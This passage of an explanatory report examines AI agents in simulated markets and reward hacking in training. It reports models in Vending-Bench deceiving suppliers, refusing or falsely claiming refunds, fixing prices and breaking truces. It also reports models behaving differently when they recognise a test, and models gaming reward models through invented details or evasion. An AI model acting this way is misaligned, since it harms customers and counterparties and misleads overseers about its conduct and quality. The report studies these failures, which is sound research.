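Tang and colleagues' market could not collapse in this way, because buyers had to choose a tool and the good tools could not leave. The damage came from buyers choosing the wrong tools. But with the numbers used above, buyers end up 10 worse off than if they had bought nothing, and in a real store many would stop buying. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) predicts that good sellers would leave too, since a provider that invests in reliability earns no premium if its advertisement looks the same as an exaggerator's. Testing an agent before hiring it helps only for a while, because its provider can later switch to a cheaper model without changing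 the advertisement.

Trade can also survive a lot of dishonesty. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI "experts" sold treatments to AI consumers who had to trust the experts not to defraud them. When they met only once, many consumers stayed away and markets broke down. When they met repeatedly, the experts cut their prices, consumers came back, and the market created far more value, even though fraud was widespread. The consumers focused mostly on price and did too little to punish experts who cheated. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, sellers of data tools could not compete on price, so the experiment could not show how far lower prices might have made up for poor information.

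### Instructing the sellers or warning the buyers

Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer and added one sentence to the sellers' objective, telling them to claim only what their tools return. Over the last five rounds, task success with Gemini sellers was 94 percent, compared with 41 percent without the sentence. Unsupported claims fell from 3.9 to 0.8 per description. Claude Code's success rate with the vendors' original descriptions was 87 or 88 percent, so rewriting created value when the sellers had that instruction.

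Pressure had the opposite effect on Gemini sellers. When they were told in the objective that their revenue depended entirely on being selected, unsupported claims rose to 5.4 and success fell to 30 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers behaved much the same under every objective, with success at 92 or 93 percent.

A single sentence is an easy remedy, but the vendor decides whether to include it. The vendor of the contact database wins no customers with an accurate description, so it has good reason to leave the sentence out. All ten sellers received the sentence at once, so the experiment cannot show how many could go without it before the market suffered. The store is better placed to act because it can see what each tool returns and could publish those results.

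*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) gave AI agents a request and two tool listings, varying one thing at a time. Unverifiable praise, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models, at least as much as a verifiable specification did. When the two tools were equally good, the praise only took business from the rival seller. When the praised tool's limit was too small for the job, the smaller model chose it 51 percent of the time, up from 16 percent without the praise, so the user lost too. Warning the buyers seems to do little to reduce the effect.

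In an exploratory test, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models. A "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five. The smaller OpenAI model picked the capable tool 88 percent of the time when the listings gave each tool's limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, compared with 49 percent when it read the same limits in prose beside praise for the weaker tool. Wang calls the main results provisional, pending a blind rating of the phrases.

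### Writing to rank well

Rewriting tool descriptions is one form of generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing text so that AI systems will cite or recommend it more often. The practice is already a business, and *GEOHunter* (2026) traced one paid network across three Chinese platforms, finding 1,985 accounts with an estimated 466,357 promotional placements. The network supplied between 4.5 and 20 percent of the retrievable pages that nine AI search engines cited, depending on how strictly pages are attributed to it. On eight of the engines, 52 percent of answers named its clients, compared with 68 percent for the leading brands in each category. These figures measure visibility, so they don't show whether the clients' products were worse than the ones they displaced.

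*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues that honest and malicious optimisers pursue the same objective under different constraints. Honest optimisers raise their visibility scores by making facts clearer and easier to verify, while malicious ones will also raise them by inventing statistics and endorsements.

Sellers seeking visibility also compete for a fixed number of places. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of rewriting documents so that a model would cite them earlier. Most had little effect. The best moved a retail product up by 0.36 places on average, whereas putting the original text first in the material the model read moved it up by 2.77. The average gain shrank towards zero as more writers adopted the best methods. Puerto and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, which is accurate for the writers, since one document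 can rise only if another falls. Readers may still gain or lose, depending on how the rewriting changes the documents.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the documents with material from the same benchmark. In each round, one model ranked the documents for a query. A statistical procedure then compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and the number of statistics, and picked the five that best predicted success. A second model, instructed to preserve the facts, rewrote just under a third of the other documents to make them more like the top tenth on those five features. A third model scored quality from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

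After 20 rounds, Gao and colleagues compared the documents' quality with its starting level. They also calculated alignment, the correlation between a document's quality and its closeness to the winners' profile. An alignment of 1 would mean that the documents closest to the profile were always the best, and an alignment of 0 would mean that closeness to the profile didn't help predict quality.

| Type of document | Quality, start | Quality, end | Alignment, start | Alignment, end |
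|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 3.51 | 3.62 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Video games | 2.27 | 2.23 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Books | 3.02 | 2.84 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Web pages | 2.91 | 2.83 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| News | 2.20 | 2.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Debate | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Retail descriptions improved, so readers gained something from the competition between writers. Book descriptions got worse. In news and debate, quality barely changed, and the writers' effort went into changing their positions relative to one another, which is rent-seeking.

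Alignment fell in all six areas, but it was weak from the start and it fluctuated. For news, it was 0.19 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and 0.06 after 20. In news, retail and debate only, Gao and colleagues also had documents rewritten towards randomly chosen features instead of a higher ranking. Alignment then fell by 0.04 for news and did not fall for retail or debate, so rewriting for a higher ranking seems to account for most of the decline in those three areas.

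CHASE shows no collapse like the one Gemini sellers caused, and the documents for each query hardly became more alike. The most likely reason is that authors were told to preserve facts. Only 3.4 percent of 3,472 audited rewrites contained invented material, so authors competed mostly on presentation, which can make a retail description clearer. The two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive. Gao and colleagues kept the ranking model fixed, whereas the owner of a real search engine can change the ranking once authors have learned to exploit it.

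## What does profit hide when AI agents run competing businesses?

Profit hides what customers, suppliers and rivals lost while the agent was earning it. In Tang and colleagues' market, the sellers could compete only by rewriting descriptions. An agent that runs a whole business also sets prices, bargains with suppliers, handles complaints and can make deals with competitors, so it has many more ways to raise its profit without creating value. The best-known test of such agents scores them only on their bank balances, but it also keeps their emails, payments and some of their written reasoning, which show where part of the money came from.

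### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders goods by email, fills the machine and sets the prices. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or try to cheat, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs.

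*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) also simulates the customers. In the first version, a language model gave each product a reference price, a usual level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. A program then calculated each day's sales from these numbers, the weather and the day of the week. A formula like this implies how many people would buy at each price, so it could also give an estimate of what customers gain from their purchases. The score leaves out this gain, since it was the agent's cash plus its unsold stock in the first version and is only the money in the bank in the second.

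In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can see one another's prices, exchange emails, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance.

The agents' instructions have varied. The published ones for Vending-Bench 2 give the main goal as maximising profits and the bank balance, and state that nothing else will count. Manthorpe's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in February 2026, was told to do "whatever it takes". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the task in a July Arena round as making more money than the other models. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) searched the stored instructions for another set of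 Arena games and found nothing forbidding or encouraging deception or collusion.

Suppose an agent can spend $10 on something that costs a rival $30 and brings in no extra sales. An agent with the goal of maximizing its own balance will not do it, but one with the goal of finishing ahead of its rival will, because it gains $20 relative to the rival, even though welfare falls by $40. In Kalai and Kalai's terms, the goal of finishing ahead rewards the opposed part of the game and ignores the shared part.

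### How the models earned their balances

Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59 on its own, above the previous record of $5,478.16. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it did so partly by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history and telling a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. Claude World adds that it got a 40 percent discount by claiming to be a loyal customer who bought from nobody else, and that in its year-end notes it praised "refund avoidance" for saving hundreds of dollars.

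A model could do well without refusing refunds or lying to suppliers about prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in the Arena, although it refunded every customer who complained about a faulty item and Opus 4.7 refunded none. GPT-5.5 joined some price cartels, but the prices it cited to suppliers were real, as Andon Labs noted in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

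Opus 4.8, released in May, was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned much less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception of the earlier kind, though the model still fixed prices. In one game, it raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent under an agreement with two rivals. It also threatened to start a price war if competitors cut their prices.

Most of the recorded causes of Opus 4.8's lower profit were ordinary mistakes rather than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine nearly empty. Both mistakes lowered its balance, but the first transferred money to swindlers, while the second failed to create value because people who wanted a drink could not buy one. Opus 4.8 also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and in that case its honesty may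 have reduced its profit.

In June, Claude Fable 5 played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 formed them more often partly because it wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to propose coordination. Fable 5 still finished last in the Arena, so someone who looked only at the balances would have had no reason to suspect it of collusion.

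Claude Opus 5 followed in July with a record average of $11,182. It earned this in runs where it had the market to itself, although TechRepublic and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* both present it as the result of competition with other models. In that month's Arena round, Opus 5 ended with about $7,000, according to TechFeed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third with about $3,200. The mix-up matters because Opus 5 had no rivals in the runs behind the $11,182, so that figure can't include any gains from breaking truces with them.

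Andon Labs tested three newer models in September. The table shows their balances along with those of the two leading models from July, which are in the first two rows. Arena balances are comparable only within a round.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Recorded conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it; broke 2 truces; refunded $655 |
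| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games; broke 11 truces; refunded $8.54 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | No collusion; lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | No collusion; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | No collusion; lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |

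The refunds show that a transfer of this kind may change a score very little. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded customers $655 over six games, or about $109 a game, which is 1.5 percent of its final balance. Opus 5 refunded about $1.40 a game. In one run, according to TechRepublic, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

Lies to suppliers also mostly transfer money rather than create value. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented figure, which saves $35 on 100 sodas. Unless the new supplier had lower costs, all of that saving came out of the suppliers' margins. Welfare would have been the same if Opus 5.5 had asked for $1.00 without lying and got it, but the supplier would have agreed to the price knowing the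 facts.

GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable model, was also one of the most honest. It averaged $15,515 alone, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. A false statement counts as a lie here only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

### What a cartel costs, and who gains when it breaks

A price cartel usually does more damage than a false quote, because it stops some sales from happening at all. Suppose that people near a row of vending machines buy 100 − 20p drinks a day when the price is p dollars, and that each drink costs its seller $1. At a price of $2 they buy 60 drinks, and the sellers' profit is 60. Nobody would pay more than $5, so the customers' surplus is

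½ × (5 − 2) × 60 = 90

If the sellers agree to charge $3, customers buy only 40 drinks. Profit rises to 80 and the customers' surplus falls to

½ × (5 − 3) × 40 = 40

The sellers gain $20, which would count as an improvement of a third in a score based on profit, but customers lose $50 and welfare falls by $30. In the accounting identity, the sellers' gain equals the change in welfare plus the customers' loss (20 = −30 + 50). Customers pay an extra dollar for each of the 40 drinks they still buy, which moves $40 to the sellers. The 20 drinks they no longer buy would have given customers $10 of surplus and sellers $20 of profit, and that $30 is lost.

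Now suppose two sellers split the market equally when their prices match, and everyone buys from the cheaper machine when they don't.

| What the sellers do | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 150 |
| Both keep a pact to charge $3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| The first breaks the pact and charges $2.90 | 79.80 | 0 | 44.10 | 123.90 |

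The first seller gains 39.80 by breaking its promise, and its partner loses 40. Customers gain 4.10 and welfare rises by 3.90. Customers are still far worse off at $2.90 than they were before anyone proposed a pact, so whether the first seller has helped them depends on the baseline. If the partner then goes back to $2 and the first seller has to follow, customers recover the full 50 that the pact cost them.

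GPT-5.6 Sol did almost exactly this in July. The agents all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price of $2.15. It then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). Customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so a price one cent lower is enough to take most of a rival's sales. Those customers saved a cent a bottle, and almost everything Sol gained came from the sellers it had tricked.

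Opus 5 broke 11 truces, which is good evidence that another firm should not trust it. But if those truces were agreements between firms not to undercut each other, keeping them longer would have cost customers more, so an agent's honesty needs to be measured separately from the harm it does.

Broken promises can also destroy value. Agents in the Arena sometimes combine their orders to reach a supplier's minimum, which can lower costs without raising prices. An agent will find these deals harder to make once its partners have stopped believing its promises.

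### What the agents wrote to each other

To measure honesty, Li and colleagues examined 2,583 emails between agents from 20 Arena games involving 13 models, and sorted them in three steps. First, a language model assigned each email to a category without being shown which model wrote it. Threats, manipulation, false claims and proposals to coordinate retail prices counted as misaligned, while ordinary price changes, joint purchasing and refusals to collude did not.

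In the second step, a model listed the checkable claims in each email, such as those about prices, stock or past payments, and a program compared them with the simulator's records. Any email with a materially false claim went into the misaligned group, even if it had passed the first step. In the third step, another model looked for signs of intent in a summary of the sender's reasoning from just before the email.

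About 325 of the emails, or 12.6 percent, were misaligned. Every game had some, and so did 59 of the 79 businesses. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21 percent involved collusion. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with judging models from Google and OpenAI, the overall rate was 11.5 and 10.4 percent, respectively. The true rate may be higher, because the first step of the analysis caught only 57 percent of the misaligned emails in a sample of 50 that one researcher had labelled by hand.

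The 12.6 percent figure counts false claims, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Most of these claims were about something the agent said it had already done, such as paying a rival or sending goods. All 137 false claims about payments contradicted a bank record that the agent could open, and in 73 percent of these cases it had looked at that record within the previous simulated day. The agent may have lied, misread the record or lost track. The main judge did not confirm intent to deceive in any of the 131 emails with false claims for which reasoning was available. The emails where it did confirm intent were mostly about collusion. The summaries leave out much of the reasoning, so the agents may still have meant to deceive, and a rival who never receives a payment loses the money whether or not they did.

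The study also found no sign that more capable models behave better or worse. Li and colleagues ranked twelve of the models by the profit they made when running a machine alone, and compared that ranking with the share of misaligned emails each one sent. The correlation was −0.07, where zero means no relationship, so a firm that chose its agent by profit would have learned almost nothing about how often it sent such emails. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest link. Still, the shares ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent, and they differed more between versions from one company than between companies.

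Circumstances were better predictors of whether an email would be misaligned. The odds were 1.65 times as high when one of the last five emails from the same rival had been misaligned. They were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, though this link was weaker with the other judges. The odds also fell by about a tenth every thirty days of the game. Li and colleagues had expected misconduct to increase as the end approached and could not explain the decline. These are correlations, so they don't show that one dishonest email causes the next.

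The same models averaged $1,447 in profit in the Arena and $3,076 on their own. The value they created did not necessarily fall by half, because some of the missing profit may have gone to customers through lower prices. In the cartel example, a price cut from $3 to $2 costs the sellers $20 and gains customers $50. Some of the missing profit may also have been wasted on goods that did not sell.

### High prices without an agreement

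A study of emails cannot detect collusion that happens without them. Sellers can keep prices high without promising each other anything, by watching and responding to one another's prices. In the two-seller example, each earns 40 a day if both charge $3. A seller that undercuts slightly earns almost 80 for one day, but if its rival then drops to $2, both earn 30 a day from then on. Undercutting gains almost 40 once and loses 10 on every later day, so it doesn't pay if the sellers expect to compete for more than four further days.

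Economists call this tacit collusion, and they had found it in pricing software before language models were used to set prices. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues of simpler programs that learned by trial and error. They also cite *Algorithmic collusion by large language models* (2024), in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found tacit collusion between language models that set prices and could see each other's prices.

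A high price does customers the same harm whether or not the sellers agreed on it in writing. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 once turned down an invitation to join a cartel, writing that it would not enter into any agreement to fix prices, while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A check of its emails would have found a refusal. Matching a rival's price is normal and lawful in most shops, so the decision to match proves little by itself. An observer would need to know what prices would have been without the matching.

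Collusion of this kind may be less stable in real markets than in experiments with identical agents. According to Li and colleagues' summary, Keppo and colleagues found in *On the fragility of AI agent collusion* (2026) that it weakens when agents differ in the ways that real deployments usually do. The example above suggests one reason. An agent that looks a month ahead will hold its price at $3, but an agent that cares only about today's sales will undercut at once, and then the other has to respond. Having more sellers can also weaken collusion. With four sellers instead of two, each earns 20 a day at $3 and 15 at $2, so undercutting gains 60 and then loses only 5 a day. Holding the price at $3 earns more overall only after more than twelve further days.

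Talking can overcome some of these differences. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its Arena rivals to a cartel, although they ran on models from three companies. In one email, it proposed prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water to a machine run by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the Fable 5 games, however, GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation and remained free to undercut the other two. This may partly explain why Fable 5 gained so little from its cartels, though nobody has tested that.

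### Do the models misbehave because they know it is a simulation?

A model that knows its customers are imaginary may treat the whole year as a game, in which deception is no more fraudulent than bluffing at poker. Andon Labs provides direct evidence of this, quoting Fable 5's reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model does treat the year as a game, we could infer little from its conduct in the Arena about how it would run a real shop.

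Other parts of the Fable 5 record fit this explanation less well. Early in one run, the model wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" and leave it with plausible deniability. It would have had no use for deniability if it thought nothing in the simulation mattered. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, although the insurers were as imaginary as the customers. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided misconduct that would be easy to detect and allowed itself misconduct that would be hard to detect.

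Opus 4.8 also often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it wondered whether the designers had built in a punishment for collusion. It sometimes declined because the plan was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave ethical reasons for refusing. An agent that behaves well for fear of being caught might be more or less honest in a real business than in the simulation, depending on whether a competition authority is checking and can impose fines.

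Such an agent had little to fear in the Arena. In July the agents could report one another to management, but every report got the same automatic reply that management might or might not act on it. Management never did. The July games therefore partly measured how models compete when no one enforces the rules, which limits the comparison with real commerce whether or not the models believed their customers were real.

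Knowing that it is being tested can also distort a model's profit score. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and remembered the paper that described it, including each product's reference price, usual sales and elasticity. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since the benchmark's public description mentions suppliers that cheat and customers who demand refunds. But its low balance is weak evidence about how it would manage a business it believed was real.

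To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same model many times with the same incentives, changing only the clues that the business is simulated. Experiments with real commerce offer a rougher comparison. Anthropic's Project Deal used real belongings. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI agents think up their own businesses and sell to real customers, though the agents still compete on profit alone. By early December 2026, one of these businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

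## How much of a rising reward score is real improvement?

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that only 34 to 59 percent of the rise in their models' reward scores was real improvement, as judged by a second score they trusted more. Profit at least counts money the principal receives, but many developers instead train a model to get high scores from a reward model, another model that scores its answers. Those scores can rise when nobody is better off, not even the principal.

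### How a reward model stands in for quality

To build a reward model, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer people prefer. They then train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard method, the scores r of two answers imply a probability that A beats B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and 88 percent of the time if it leads by two points. Developers then use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour.

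The score is a proxy reward, so it contains errors. Suppose a model can answer a question in two equally useful ways, and the reward model overrates one by a point and underrates the other by a point. If the model uses both equally often, the average error is zero. Training teaches it to use only the overrated one, so its average score rises by a point while quality stays the same. If the reward model overrated both answers by a point, training would not push the model toward either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error doesn't change how answers are ranked, so errors matter when they favour some behaviours over others.

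A model's reward can rise while fewer of its answers are correct, and developers cannot detect this from the rewards alone. Suppose an automatic checker never rejects a correct answer but accepts some wrong ones. If it accepts half of the model's answers and a fifth of those are wrong, 40 percent of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 60 percent and two fifths of those are wrong, the reward has gone up but only 36 percent of answers are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, as long as the checker is its only source of information about correctness. To detect the difference, someone has to check some answers in another way.

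More preference data improves quality, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in a simplified model that the achievable quality gain grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit by only 37 percent. The square-root rule fits their experiments well, though in some of them a plain logarithm fits about equally well.

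### Rent and the capture index

Wang and colleagues compare training to regulation. The model in training is a firm, the reward model is its regulator, and the trusted score stands for social welfare. They put both scores on one scale, on which 1 is a standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores of ordinary answers vary. They then define

rent = proxy score − trusted score

capture index = 1 − (trusted gain / proxy gain)

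If the proxy score rises by 1.0 and the trusted score by 0.4, the capture index is 0.6, so 60 percent of the rise is rent. An index of 0 means all the gain is real, and an index above 1 means quality fell.

This paper uses "rent" to mean a gap between two scores, not income above what a producer needs. It uses "deadweight loss" to mean the fall in the trusted score from its peak to the end of training.

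In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained two small open models, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion. They trained each against a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model of the same sizes, with three runs for each of the four pairings. The trusted score for each answer was the average of the scores from two larger reward models. The two smaller reward models were equally accurate, each picking the answer with the higher trusted score in about 80 percent of new pairs. Two of Google's Gemma 4 models served as outside judges, and each agreed with the trusted score on about 85 or 86 percent of test pairs.

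The table shows the capture index after 600 training steps and the results of two further tests. One test consisted of 300 factual questions. The other consisted of questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, for which an honest answer would be that the model could not verify them.

| Model | Reward model | Capture index | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about non-existent things |
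|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before this training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Before this training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Rent made up 41 to 66 percent of the proxy gain, but quality levelled off rather than collapsing. In one run, the trusted score stopped rising after step 370 while the proxy score kept climbing. The capture index in that run rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. Deadweight loss never exceeded 0.10.

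Some of this rent would appear even if the models had learned no tricks. The correlation between each proxy score and the trusted score was about 0.71. If the relationship is linear, an answer that is one unit better on the proxy is on average only 0.71 units better on the trusted score, so choosing high-scoring answers would by itself give an index of about 0.29. When Wang and colleagues picked the highest-scoring answers from large batches written by the starting models, the index was between 0.24 and 0.37. The trained Qwen models were not far above that range, while the Llama models were well above it. Wang and colleagues think the Llama models did worse because they started weaker and had less real quality to gain.

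Quality can rise with training and then fall instead of leveling off, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model trained to answer medical questions. During training, a weaker judge scored the model's answers against a list of criteria. On a separate set of test questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers gained citations and legal jargon while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points.

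Wang and colleagues attribute their plateau to the penalty for straying from the original model. They offer little evidence for this, since their one run with a much weaker penalty had a deadweight loss of 0.067, within the range of the main runs.

### What each reward model paid for

Neither reward model checked facts, and each rewarded something different instead. The Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 higher than an honest admission of uncertainty, although their trusted score was 0.80 to 1.12 lower. Models trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97 to 100 percent of the tests. The Llama reward model favoured signs of diligence, and models trained against it left 67 to 98 percent of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

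The evasion was the larger change, because both models already invented details in most of the tests before this training. Someone who tested only for invented details would have considered training with the Llama reward model a success and missed that one model had almost stopped answering factual questions.

All four pairings also answered fewer factual questions correctly than the starting models did. The trusted score that levelled off was an average over 500 general prompts, so it could have levelled off even if the models became much less useful to people who want facts.

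Training did not make the models agree with users' mistakes more often. The trusted score marked such answers down by 0.40 to 1.43, but the reward models hardly distinguished them from other answers, so the trained models had little to gain by agreeing more. This supports the paper's view that models learn what the reward model rewards, not everything it overlooks. The Llama model's made-up answers fit this view less well. The Llama reward model at first scored them above honest uncertainty, yet training made them rarer, perhaps because evasion scored even better.

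The reward for style also differed between reward models. Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from finished answers and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35 percent of the added rent when both models were Qwen, but for at most 4 percent with the Llama reward model. General remedies may therefore miss the features that a particular reward model scores too highly. A length penalty made answers much shorter, but the outside judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model only 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent without the penalty.

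### Is some distortion unavoidable?

Raising a score without achieving what it stands for is usually called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that it is an equilibrium, the predictable result of training on an incomplete measure. The main proof assumes that quality has several aspects, the evaluation covers only some of them, the model responds to the evaluation, and the model has limited effort to divide among the aspects.

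Let an aspect of quality be worth w to the principal and earn a reward r if the evaluation measures it. The model then acts as if the aspect had the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it

(1 − λ)w if it does not

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the model's behaviour compared with the principal's real aims.

For example, suppose style and accuracy are each worth 1, the evaluation rewards only style, with a weight of 1, and λ is one half. The model then gives style a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of one half. If each kind of quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it and the model has 10 units of effort, it spends 8 on style and 2 on accuracy, for a total quality of 4.24. An even split would give the highest possible total, 4.47, so this large distortion of effort lowers total quality by only about 5 percent.

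The proof compares the trained model with this ideal, not with the model before training. If the untrained model could manage only 4 units of effort and divided them equally, its total quality was 2.83. Training then raised its total quality by half and left its effort on accuracy unchanged, but the result still counts as reward hacking. So the theory does not predict that quality will fall.

A fifth assumption concerns agents with tools. Each tool adds an aspect of quality, and so do at least some pairs of tools, because an agent can use each one properly and still combine them badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 aspects and 20 tools create 210. Wang and Huang prove that the share covered by the evaluation falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. But this share counts every aspect equally, and most combinations might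 matter little. They acknowledge that the distortion is weaker when effort on a measured aspect improves an unmeasured one. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

### Checking answers during training

If the trouble comes from what the reward leaves out, developers can check some answers with a better measure. Wang and colleagues tried this with the Qwen model and the Qwen reward model. An answer that escaped a check earned its proxy score as usual, while a checked answer earned

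trusted score − F × (rent above a tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine. They varied F and the share of answers checked so that the expected fine stayed the same. If an answer's rent was 0.5 above the tolerance, for instance, it faced either a 2 percent chance of losing 25 points or a 20 percent chance of losing 2.5, an expected fine of 0.5 in both cases.

| Answers checked | F | How often judges preferred the trained model to the starting model | Capture index |
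|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| All | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent mild checks worked better than rare severe ones. The 2 percent checks halved the capture index but hardly changed the outside judges' verdict. This shows why those judges were necessary, since the trusted score is no longer an independent test once it is part of the reward.

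Rare, large fines and frequent, smaller ones gave different results, although a theory of deterrence based only on the expected fine would predict equal ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that rare, very large fines made training erratic because a few fined answers dominated each update. Frequent checks also put more of the trusted score into the reward, but that seems to explain only part of the effect, since checking 5 percent of answers without any fine raised the judges' preference to just 68.0 percent. Even with the expected fine held equal, checking 20 percent of answers takes ten times as many checks as checking 2 percent.

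It is less clear whether developers should randomly choose which answers to check. Wang and colleagues found random checks about as effective, per check, as targeted ones. But *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in coding tasks, targeted checks stopped cheating while random ones did not, and that the size of the penalty also mattered. Tentative evidence also suggests that models adapt to checks they can predict.

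*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes a grader that gives zero reward to any attempt in which it confirms cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training, but this figure excludes any cheating the grader missed.

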